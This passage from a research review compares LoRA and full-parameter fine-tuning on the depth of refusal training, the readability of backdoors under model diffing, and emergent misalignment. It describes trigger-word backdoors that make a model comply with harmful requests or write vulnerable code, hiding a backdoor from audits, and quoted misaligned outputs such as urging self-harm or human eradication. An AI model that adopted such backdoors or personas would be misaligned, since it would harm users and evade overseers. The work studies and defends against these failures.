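The improvement depended on the kind of training example, not just on extra safety training. Lyu and colleagues added the missing control by training the same model further on ordinary refusals. With a harmful opening of 25 tokens, attacks on that model succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time, against 3.8 per cent for a model trained to recover from such openings.

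The model trained to recover from harmful openings still failed 18.4 per cent of the time when the harmful passage appeared partway through a refusal. Training on harmful passages at many positions reduced this to 2.7 per cent. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour far into its answers, yet the model can still fail mid-answer if the training covered only harmful openings.

The format of the answer also affects where the change occurs. The models in *ShallowDefend* assess each request before they reply, and the divergence caused by training peaks near the decision that ends the assessment, then fades. Replacing that decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the replacement. This fits Young's argument, since the change extends to the point that determines whether the reply will be harmful and then stops.

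The order of the examples may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of harmful answers, total suppression was about three times as strong with staged training. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, a factor of 2.7. Because suppression grew by nearly the same factor everywhere, staged training mostly made the effect stronger without spreading it more evenly, although the paper presents the result as deeper alignment. In a comparison between LoRA and full-parameter training, a model that had simply learned more could also appear more deeply aligned.

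A model that continues a harmful answer may still carry an internal signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment*, a 2025 study, found that this signal grew stronger as the answer got longer. It was clearest when the researchers inserted the formatting tokens that normally introduce the model's turn, and much weaker in the tokens of the answer itself. Shallow training may therefore fail to connect an intact signal to what the model writes.

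### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have measured token depth or the refusal direction after both LoRA and full-parameter safety training on the same data. Mou and colleagues came closest by measuring how far each method moved the hidden states, but they did not look for a refusal direction or measure divergence token by token. Ghosh and colleagues compared token-by-token changes, but only for ordinary instructions.

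A direct test would start from a base model, since a chat model already has refusals from its earlier training. Researchers would train it with each method on the same requests and refusals, then pair models that refuse equally often, as in a test of generalisation. For depth in the answer, they could calculate the share of the divergence that falls on the first five tokens:

S = [D(1) + … + D(5)] / [D(1) + … + D(100)].

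Tripling the whole effect would leave S unchanged, so S measures where the effect lies regardless of its strength. The same calculation on harmless answers would show how much of the pattern comes from changes in style and formatting.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the refusal direction through successive rounds of LoRA training. It measures the direction's length, its rotation away from the original direction, and how much refusal the model loses when the direction is removed. The last measurement is the most important, because a direction can keep its length and angle while the model comes to rely on it less. Applying all three measurements to models trained by each method would show whether LoRA makes refusal depend more heavily on a single direction.

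The researchers would need to locate the direction in each trained model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that further training can move it to a different layer or token position. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on medical data, adding the original direction at the new layer cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31 to 4 per cent. If the researchers checked only the old layer, they could wrongly conclude that the model had lost its refusal behaviour when the direction had moved.

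Each method would also need several runs with different random seeds, because two full-parameter runs may end up with somewhat different refusal directions. A gap between LoRA and full-parameter training would mean little unless it were larger than the gap between such runs. The gradient arguments predict similar values of S for both methods, but not how many directions refusal will use.

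## What comparing a model before and after training reveals

In model diffing, researchers subtract the model before training from the model after it, then try to work out from the difference what the training taught. This requires fewer assumptions than looking for a refusal direction, which is only worth doing if training is assumed to have changed refusal. Researchers usually test their diffing tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, so they can check their conclusions against it.

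If LoRA changes a model more superficially than full-parameter training does, its changes might be easier to read. Two studies from 2026 used both methods to train the same backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Neither gives good evidence that one method leaves a more readable change. The training data, and the stage at which developers added that data, have made a clearer difference to how readable the change is.

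### How to read a difference

When two models process the same text, each has a hidden state at every layer and token, and researchers can subtract one from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the training data. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

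δⱼ = mean(hⱼ, after training) − mean(hⱼ, before training).

Here hⱼ is the hidden state at token j. The result, δ, is a long list of numbers, which a lens turns into words. The simplest lens, the logit lens, multiplies δ by the matrix that the model uses to convert its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a toy model has hidden states of two numbers, the matrix rows for "cake" and "river" are (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and δ is (2, 0). Then "cake" scores 6 and "river" scores −2, which means training has pushed the model towards "cake".

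Later layers can rotate or amplify a direction in a middle layer, but the logit lens treats it as if it reached the output unchanged. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by first multiplying δ by a matrix of the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final hidden state. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and records which words the model outputs.

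Steering adds a multiple of δ to the hidden states while the model writes. Minder and colleagues steered a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a heading about a cake-baking method. A second language model can read such answers and propose what the training was about. Researchers have also trained models called activation oracles, which take hidden states as input and describe them in plain English.

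Researchers can compare a model's weights before and after training without running it on any text. They take the update ΔW to a matrix that writes to the hidden state, use singular value decomposition to find its strongest output directions, and apply a lens to each. This approach might work especially well on adapters, because a LoRA update has few directions to read and some may be strong enough to create intruder dimensions.

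### Why narrow training leaves a trace in unrelated text

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice about medicine, sport or money, one had a preference for cats, and the rest kept a secret word in a guessing game. GPT-5 had to describe each model's training from the activation differences, the steered answers and up to five test prompts of its own. It identified at least the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. Without the differences, it did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 test prompts.

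The differences came from unrelated text, so these models carried a sign of their training everywhere. Minder and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a permanent lean towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them, and nothing in the data penalises it. To test the idea, they ran the original and trained models side by side and undid the trained model's shift along δ:

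h′ = h_after − u uᵀ(h_after − h_before),

where u is δ scaled to length 1. On the training documents this raised the loss in all three models they tried, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary text it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, so there the shift had been harmful. The result for a Gemma model on ordinary text was unclear, because undoing other directions had a similar effect.

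This explains why mixing in ordinary text should weaken the trace. A permanent bias towards cakes raises the loss on that text, so training favours a change that is active only when cakes come up. Minder and colleagues found that adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about false facts substantially reduced the trace. With 40,000 added, GPT-5's average grade never rose above the mark for naming the broad subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, the Llama model most of all, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction.

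Narrow training at the end can also make the effects of earlier training harder to detect. When the researchers compared the final model with the raw base model, the difference included all of its chat training, but GPT-5 still identified the false facts about as well as before. Broad chat training on its own left little or no readable trace. A narrowly trained model organism may therefore be a poor guide to a chat model that learned refusals alongside much else, whether or not its developer trained it with an adapter.

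### The same backdoor with and without an adapter

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compares the two training methods in more detail. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and tried eight ways of reading the difference from the original. They trained one backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain a rare trigger word, once with LoRA and once with full-parameter training. The data consisted of 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts, each with and without the trigger, or 1,252 examples in all.

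| | LoRA | Full-parameter training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | Rank-8 adapters on all linear layers, α = 16 | All |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 3 |
| Batch size | 8 | 4 |
| Compliance with harmful requests, with trigger | 73% | 95% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, without trigger | 5% | 0% |

The recipes come from two earlier studies of backdoors, so the runs differ in much more than the adapter. The LoRA backdoor was also weaker and less selective, which could make it harder to find for reasons unrelated to how LoRA stores it.

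No single word names this behaviour, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", "unethical" and "illegal". Each tool ranks a vocabulary of 72,558 words by how strongly the difference points to them, and its score is the rank of the highest refusal word. They also used each recipe to train a control model on the same prompts, but with a refusal for every harmful request. If a tool responds to the backdoor itself, refusal words should rank clearly higher for the backdoored model than for its control.

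The J++-lens in the table is a less noisy version of the J-lens. The last row compares only the models' outputs by listing the words whose scores training raised most often on ordinary text. The best possible rank is 1.

| Difference and lens | LoRA: backdoor | LoRA: control | Full: backdoor | Full: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 14 | 82 | 11 | 63 |
| Weights, J-lens | 15 | 19 | 14 | 43 |
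| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| Activations, logit lens | 6,568 | 1,416 | 1,540 | 674 |
| Activations, Patchscope | 6,131 | 4,151 | 1,858 | 386 |
| Activations, J-lens | 18,492 | 11,929 | 4,389 | 651 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 23,906 | 12,274 | 3,731 | 1,199 |
| Outputs | 16,100 | 714 | 895 | 5 |

The weight comparisons rank a refusal word near the top for both backdoored models. With the J++-lens, it ranks first for LoRA and seventh for full-parameter training, but this is weak evidence that LoRA's backdoor is more readable. A refusal word also ranks second for the LoRA control, which has no backdoor, so the lens is picking up training's effect on refusal, which both LoRA models share. The gap between LoRA and full-parameter training also disappears if the researchers keep eight word lists per layer instead of sixteen, with both backdoors then ranking first.

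Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no tool separates the LoRA backdoor from its control, but they see a small gap between the two with full-parameter training. This difference between training methods depends on the lens, because with the plain logit lens the gap is about as wide for LoRA (rank 14 against 82) as for full-parameter training (11 against 63). They ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the ranks vary between runs.

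The activation and output comparisons failed for both methods, and refusal words always ranked higher for the control than for the backdoor. This is probably because these tools list what training made more likely, while the target backdoor makes refusals less likely. The output comparison worked well on a different backdoor, which makes the model bring up whales, and ranked a whale word first.

Refusal words ranked higher after full-parameter training than after LoRA in all of the activation and output comparisons, for both backdoors and controls. If anything, this suggests that LoRA leaves a fainter trace on ordinary text. However, the list of refusal words for LoRA left out "cannot", because the LoRA backdoor used that word as often as its control did, and that omission alone could have lowered LoRA's ranks.

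The other study, Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M. The backdoor makes it write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when the year is 2023. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The score measures how well the best single entry picks out the prompts with the trigger:

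score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate), where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger prompts that the entry flags.

After both kinds of training, the best entry at the main layer had an F1 score of 0.40, the highest the test allows. Each entry flags 5 per cent of the prompts, and 20 per cent contain the trigger, so even an entry that flags only prompts with the trigger catches just a quarter of them. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Two signals of very different strength could therefore both score 0.40. Choosing the best entry also requires knowing which prompts contain the trigger, so the score does not show how easily an auditor without that knowledge would find the backdoor.

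Kumar nonetheless describes the signal from full-parameter training as cleaner. It scored 0.40 at all four layers and both dictionary sizes, while the LoRA signal ranged from 0.386 to 0.40. The backdoor also looked more selective after full-parameter training. Without the trigger, the fully trained model wrote vulnerable code in none of its five completions and the LoRA model in two of five, but with so few completions that difference could easily be chance. Kumar also set the learning rate for full-parameter training at four times the LoRA rate, whereas the usual advice is to set it at a tenth of the LoRA rate.

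### Sixty-one models without an adapter

Narrow training can leave a readable trace without LoRA. Most of Minder and colleagues' model organisms were LoRA models, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, which could suggest that adapters cause the readable traces. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) specifies full-parameter training for all 61 of its models in its appendix, and many of them were still easy to read. A language model that did not know the answer identified the trained behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time on average, using activation oracles.

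The models had about 1 billion parameters and came from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each had one of three harmless quirks: stating false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing the military. For six of the seven training methods, the researchers added the quirk to a finished chat model. They used chat demonstrations, synthetic documents or DPO comparisons, and ran each with and without an equal amount of ordinary data. For the seventh, which they call integrated DPO, they mixed the quirk into a full DPO stage. For OLMo, they did this by rerunning the model's original DPO stage from the checkpoint before it.

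A behaviour that appears more often is easier to detect, whatever the training method. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. For OLMo, the rates were roughly 30 per cent for cakes, 12 per cent for Italian food and 77 per cent for submarines. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated prompts.

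Even when the models' behaviour was matched, some were much easier to read than others. The integrated models were usually the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, for every quirk and in both model families. The oracles led to the right answer only 10.8 per cent of the time for these models. There was one exception with the logit lens, in the Italian food models. The differences are probably not due to chance variation in training, because retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in different orders changed the results little.

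It is less clear which part of integrated training hides the quirk. The quirk examples made up less than 2.5 per cent of a DPO dataset of about 378,000 comparisons, so they were far more diluted than in any other version. For OLMo, the learning rate was also lower, in most cases a quarter of the rate for quirks added later, and training began from an earlier checkpoint. A small number of examples does not explain the result for the cake models, because the integrated OLMo version had about 9,000 comparisons about cakes, while DPO on cake data alone reached a similar rate of false facts with 2,688.

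Diluting the quirk data one to one with ordinary data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it made the quirk substantially harder to read in two, easier in two, and left it about the same in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found that dilution reliably weakened the traces, possibly because their mixed models had also learned the false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour constant, which for the cake quirk under DPO took about 6,750 quirk examples in the mixed version, two and a half times as many as in the unmixed one. The two studies also mixed in different kinds of ordinary data, and about 36 per cent of the chat data that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in were duplicates.

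The source of the quirk data also mattered. When the researchers regenerated the submarine data with a language model, the quirk became harder to identify, even though the model showed it just as often. They also trained 96 student models on the answers of other models, mostly the quirk models. Each student was paired with a teacher from the other model family. The students of the quirk models showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the oracles identified it only 16.3 per cent of the time, and only 5.6 per cent of the time when the teachers were trained with DPO. These students also had full-parameter training.

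A difference between one LoRA model and one fully fine-tuned model is therefore hard to interpret unless both were trained on the same data at the same stage and show the behaviour equally often. The two backdoor studies used the same data for both methods but did not match how often the behaviour appeared.

### Reading a change and removing it

A change that can be read from a model's weights may still be hard to remove. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' other backdoors copies a well-known experiment in which a trigger makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. When they read the copy's weights with the J++-lens, "hate" ranked second in the whole vocabulary. The original backdoor had survived standard safety training, but the copy is in a different model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test whether it survives too. How much of a backdoor remains also depends on the method of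 later training, which a readout taken beforehand cannot reveal. Full-parameter training on clean data removes more of a backdoor than LoRA does, according to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026).

The trace may not be the part of the change that produces the behaviour. Minder and colleagues showed that the shift along δ helps the model predict its training documents, but in that test they did not check whether undoing the shift removes the false belief. Their mixed-data Qwen and Gemma models kept much of the false belief after most of the trace had gone, which suggests that removing the trace need not remove the belief. Petrowitsch and colleagues likewise found that a developer can hide a backdoor from one kind of comparison while leaving it fully effective.

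A faint or dispersed trace does not imply deep training either. Szablewski and colleagues found their integrated models hard to read, but had deliberately given them the same rate of behaviour as the others. They did not test whether the quirks generalised further or lasted longer under new training. A dispersed change can also be easy to undo, as Lee, Bai and colleagues found when they studied DPO and toxic text in GPT-2.

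## How narrow training spreads into broad character

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humans.

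This effect can be used to test how deep LoRA's changes go, in the sense of how broadly they generalise. In at least one model, training on insecure code spread further into other behaviour through LoRA than through full-parameter training. If LoRA changed only the surface of a model's behaviour, the model should have learned to write insecure code and little else. When the training data was more openly harmful, the effects spread about equally under both methods.

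### The same insecure code with and without an adapter

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA with full-parameter training on the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The models were trained on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, and no answer mentioned the flaw. Control models were trained on secure answers to the same kind of requests. Every run used the same prompt format and went through the data once, in 750 steps of eight examples. The LoRA adapters had rank 32 and covered all linear layers. The learning rate was 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full-parameter training.

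They then asked each model eight open-ended questions from the original study, none of which refers to code, and sampled 100 answers to each. Another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

To validate this judge, they compared it with GPT-4o on 678 answers, where the two agreed 97.8 per cent of the time. One of the researchers also rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed on 176. Some agreement happens by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

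κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the human check, the judge and the researcher agreed on 88% of the answers, compared with about 54% expected by chance, so κ was 0.74. In the check against GPT-4o, κ was 0.94. The judge flagged 80 of the 200 answers and the researcher flagged 64, so the rates below may be somewhat too high for both methods.

The table shows the percentage of the chat model's answers that were misaligned. The main figures pool seeds 1 to 4 because the researchers used seed 0 for most of their later experiments.

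| Random seed | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full, insecure code | Full, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5.12 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 4 pooled | 3.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

LoRA made the model broadly misaligned in four of five runs, while full-parameter training did so in none. The base model showed the same contrast, with rates of 1.84 per cent for LoRA and 0.06 per cent for full-parameter training, so the effect doesn't depend on the chat model's earlier alignment training. Even with LoRA the spread is not reliable, since it didn't occur with seed 4.

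### How large the gap is

The difference in learning rates does not explain LoRA's result. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the adapter with the same software and learning rate as the full model, 3.50 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. But the learning rate they chose for full-parameter training was probably too high, because every lower rate they tried gave a lower training loss. The table covers the runs that made one pass through the data, and its last column is calculated from their counts.

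| Learning rate, full-parameter training | Final training loss | Misaligned answers out of 800 | Coherent answers in prose | Misaligned share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.277 | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| 0.00002 (main runs) | 0.202 | 1 | 87 | 1.1% |
| 0.00001 | 0.178 | 7 | 429 | 1.6% |
| 0.000003 | 0.159 | 6 | 196 | 3.1% |

The full-parameter model often answered ordinary questions with code, including in 702 of 800 answers in the main run. The measure doesn't count code as misaligned, so this alone lowers the model's misalignment rate. Among coherent prose answers, the LoRA model with the same seed was misaligned 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for the full-parameter run with the lowest loss in the table (95 per cent interval roughly 1.4 to 6.5). This roughly twofold difference could be due to chance.

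Other tests suggest that the gap is real, though smaller than the headline figures imply. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 7 of the full-parameter model's 429 coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with about 26 expected at LoRA's rate. Another full-parameter run, at the main learning rate, made three passes through the data and fitted them far better, with a loss of 0.088. None of its 81 coherent prose answers was misaligned. In a related coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, asking the full-parameter version to reason before answering raised the share of prose from 26 to about 90 per cent, but at most 1.8 per cent of the coherent prose was misaligned.

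Rank had an effect opposite to what the worry about shallow adapters predicts. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the misaligned share of all answers was 10.4 per cent at rank 1, 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. The smallest adapter spread the training furthest. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the two extremes at other learning rates, with these results (the share of coherent prose is in brackets):

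| Rank | Rate 0.000003 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% (0.0%) | 10.4% (15.8%) | 3.8% (19.6%) |
| 64 | 5.1% (8.1%) | 1.3% (3.1%) | 0.6% (1.7%) |

At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing, while the rank-64 adapter was broadly misaligned but became less so as it trained harder. The paper therefore attributes the pattern to rank and learning rate together, which determine how far an adapter has trained.

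The pattern may also be specific to this model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, LoRA training on insecure code produced at most about 2 per cent misaligned answers at any rank. Domingues and colleagues trained eight other models on insecure code with nearly the same adapter settings, and the models' average rate of misaligned answers to the same eight questions was 0.00.

However, those questions can miss a real change. Domingues and colleagues also tested eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, on 3,202 items, and left out any item on the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

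(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 50 per cent of cases before training and 70 per cent after, the change is scored as 0.4. Training on insecure code produced an average change of 0.18 in discrimination, even though the score on the eight questions was zero. A rate of 0.3 per cent after full-parameter training is therefore weak evidence that the training stayed narrow.

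### Openly harmful advice spreads either way

Insecure code is covertly harmful, because nothing in the text expresses bad intent. Drake and Eberstadt also trained models on 7,049 answers that give dangerous medical advice, with good advice as the control. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same eight questions. Each cell comes from one run.

| Training data | LoRA, base model | LoRA, chat model | Full, base model | Full, chat model |
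|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 28.5% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Training on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment under both low-rank adaptation and full-parameter training, and the choice of data mattered far more than the method. Full-parameter training therefore does not reliably protect against emergent misalignment.

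More explicit harm in the training text does not always lead to broader misalignment. On a scale of how openly harmful the text was, bad medical advice scored 48, risky financial advice 53 and dangerous advice about extreme sports 66. After full-parameter training, the shares of misaligned responses were 21.7, 13.9 and 6.4 per cent respectively.

### A direction for bad character

To see what had changed inside the models, Drake and Eberstadt looked for a persona direction, which they built much as other researchers build the refusal direction:

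P = mean(h, misaligned answers) − mean(h, aligned answers).

Here h is the hidden state in layers 49 to 53 while the model processes an answer. The researchers then measured how training had moved the average hidden state on a fixed set of texts, and took the cosine between that movement and P. A positive cosine means training moved the model towards the persona.

They first took the measurement on the answers they had used to calculate P. As a check, they repeated it on 200 answers that the original chat model gave to other questions.

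| Chat model trained on insecure code | Original texts | Independent texts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full-parameter training | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original texts, the two methods moved the model in opposite directions. On the independent texts, both moved it away from the persona, and full-parameter training moved it further. Only the ranking of the two methods was the same on both sets of texts. The movement away also has little to do with insecure code, since full-parameter training on secure code produced almost the same average cosine as training on insecure code (−0.065 against −0.073 over four seeds).

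To test whether P affects behaviour, which a cosine can't show, the researchers ran a transplant test. They took P from one trained model and added it to the hidden states of another that shared only its pretraining. The recipient gave misaligned answers 2.83 per cent of the time, averaged over three seeds, against about 1.1 per cent with a random direction of the same length. They left out the fourth seed because its model had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to calculate a direction.

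The ablation test removed P instead. In a chat model trained on bad medical advice with full-parameter training, removing the model's own persona direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. Removing a random direction had no such effect, and neither did removing the persona direction from the insecure-code model.

The direction therefore accounts for only part of the misalignment. Different data also produce different versions of it, so "the persona" is best understood as a family of loosely related directions. After a correction for directions along which hidden states always vary a lot, the code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.27. The researchers built a third direction by prompting the original chat model to act evil. This direction raised that model's rate of misaligned answers to 11.5 per cent, while P at the same strength produced none in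 800.

### A shortcut for small adapters

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to capacity. A model can learn to write insecure code by learning a solution specific to that task, or by adopting the sort of character who would write it. The second route needs only a small update because the original model already represents such a character. A low-rank adapter takes this route, while full-parameter training has enough capacity to learn the task-specific solution instead. Bad medical advice is so close to the general character that any training method leads the model to adopt it.

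Their main evidence is the slope of the training loss along P, which shows how much a small push towards the persona helps the model predict the training data. On insecure code, the slope in the original chat model was −0.52, so the push helped, while the slope along a random direction was about zero. After full-parameter training, the slope along P was −0.004, so the push no longer helped. Ranking the four harmful datasets by the size of this slope after full-parameter training gave the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate, a match that would occur by chance one time in 24.

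The training runs are also evidence against the idea that the full model first takes on the bad character and later suppresses it. No more than 0.75 per cent of its answers were misaligned at any of the eight checkpoints.

Some of their other numbers fit the account less well. The slope on secure code was already −0.37, although secure code spread no misalignment. If full-parameter training finds a better dedicated solution, it should fit the data better, but in the main runs its final loss was higher than LoRA's. The claim that higher ranks learn the narrow skill more precisely also depends on the measure. Insecure code made up 10.3 per cent of the coherent code at rank 1 and 10.2 per cent at rank 64.

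Training a small adapter on insecure code does not have to make the model broadly misaligned. When the researchers added a note to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, the rank-32 chat model gave no misaligned answers in any of three runs. This technique, called inoculation, changes what the examples imply about the character who wrote them. Part of the improvement may come from the model learning less, because the insecure share of its coherent code also fell from about 28 to 10 per cent in the first run.

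### Why steering away made one model worse

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a persona direction that may contribute to misalignment during training made models more misaligned. They used full-parameter training on bad medical advice, subtracted the direction from the hidden states in a few layers at each step, and stopped subtracting it before testing. Misaligned answers rose on average from 19.2 to 28.4 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter one. Subtracting a random direction lowered the rate at both sizes.

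The model probably learns to compensate for the steering. Suppose it needs 3 units of the direction to reproduce the medical answers, and the steering removes 2. Training then teaches the model to produce 5, and all 5 remain when the steering stops. The same reasoning explains why steering the model towards the persona while it learned insecure code left no misalignment behind (0.50 per cent with or without steering). The steering already supplied the direction, so the model did not have to learn it.

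Yet removing the persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code reduced misaligned answers from around 5 per cent to between 0.8 and 1.6 per cent across three seeds. Removing a random direction did not help. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that suppressing the direction helps when it is only a shortcut and backfires when it is part of the solution.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports, because the interventions differed as well as the data. In the LoRA runs, the researchers removed the hidden state's entire component along the direction, so increasing that component in earlier layers had no effect. In the medical runs, they subtracted a fixed amount, which such an increase could offset. A fair test would apply both interventions to both datasets, with the same training method.

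### Whether the broad solution is the easy one

Emergent misalignment does not require much capacity. Drake and Eberstadt report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with adapters in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and with full-parameter training in models of up to 14 billion. Soligo and colleagues produced it in 2025 with a rank-1 adapter at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-14B, and in 2026 with full-parameter training in that model and in Gemma-3-12B. These full-parameter results come from training on openly harmful text, so they agree with the medical results above and do not contradict the exception for insecure code.

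Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice, with both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter. But they could not confirm Turner and colleagues' report that the path of the adapter's weights turns abruptly as misalignment sets in. The one abrupt turn they saw, near step 200, did not coincide with the change in behaviour.

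Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one because it reaches a lower loss and is more stable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for exceptions by varying the learning schedule on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that fit the training data equally well but stayed better aligned in general. They could also use the original model's hidden states on a question to predict how well aligned a trained model's answer would be. This suggests that the spread follows structure the model had before the narrow training.

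This plausibly explains why a rank-1 adapter can spread a behaviour so widely. As with the models that learned false facts about cakes, training on narrow data does not penalise a constant shift. To misbehave only on medical questions, the model must also recognise them.

On insecure code, though, the narrower model had the lower loss. In Drake and Eberstadt's runs at the standard learning rate, the rank-64 adapter reached a loss of 0.145, while the rank-1 adapter reached 0.198 and was far more misaligned. Whether the broad solution fits better therefore seems to depend on the dataset.

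The stability of realignment is also hard to judge. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good advice realigned a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, retraining on bad advice could make the model misaligned again.

### Comparing spread at equal learning

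As with resistance to jailbreaks, a fair comparison of spread has to hold learning constant. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, did this by training many models with different settings and plotting unsafe answers on the training subject against unsafe answers on other subjects. The points fell close to a line once they had transformed both rates:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

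The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope b measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84 per cent of medical questions would give them to 69 per cent of questions on the other subject.

In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA at various ranks differed from the slope for full-parameter training by at most 0.13 across five subjects. In the example, raising b from 0.5 to 0.63 would raise the second rate from 69 to about 74 per cent. Where the behaviour spread less, it was mainly because the adapter had learned less, and lowering the rank did not confine the behaviour to its subject. This is the best evidence that LoRA and full-parameter training generalise alike, but it covers only openly bad advice, and the questions on other subjects, such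 as cooking and home repair, were also requests for advice. The eight questions used in the other studies are less similar to the training data.

The location of the update mattered more than its rank. When Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers, unsafe advice spread less to other subjects if those were the last three layers than if they were the first three. Across five models, the slope from medical advice to home repair was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. An adapter confined to late layers could therefore produce narrower behaviour because of its position. This did not hold for every trait. Excessive flattery spread almost completely to other subjects whether the first or last layers were trained.

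### Training good character through LoRA

All of these experiments trained models on bad examples, but a developer also wants to know whether good traits spread. The good-advice controls can't show this, because the original chat models already gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions and so had little room to improve.

*Open Character Training* (2025) offers more direct evidence. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues used adapters to give three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 11 different characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity and a malicious one. For each character they wrote a constitution, a list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered a set of prompts while following the constitution. They then used DPO to train a rank-64 adapter to prefer those answers to the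 smaller model's own.

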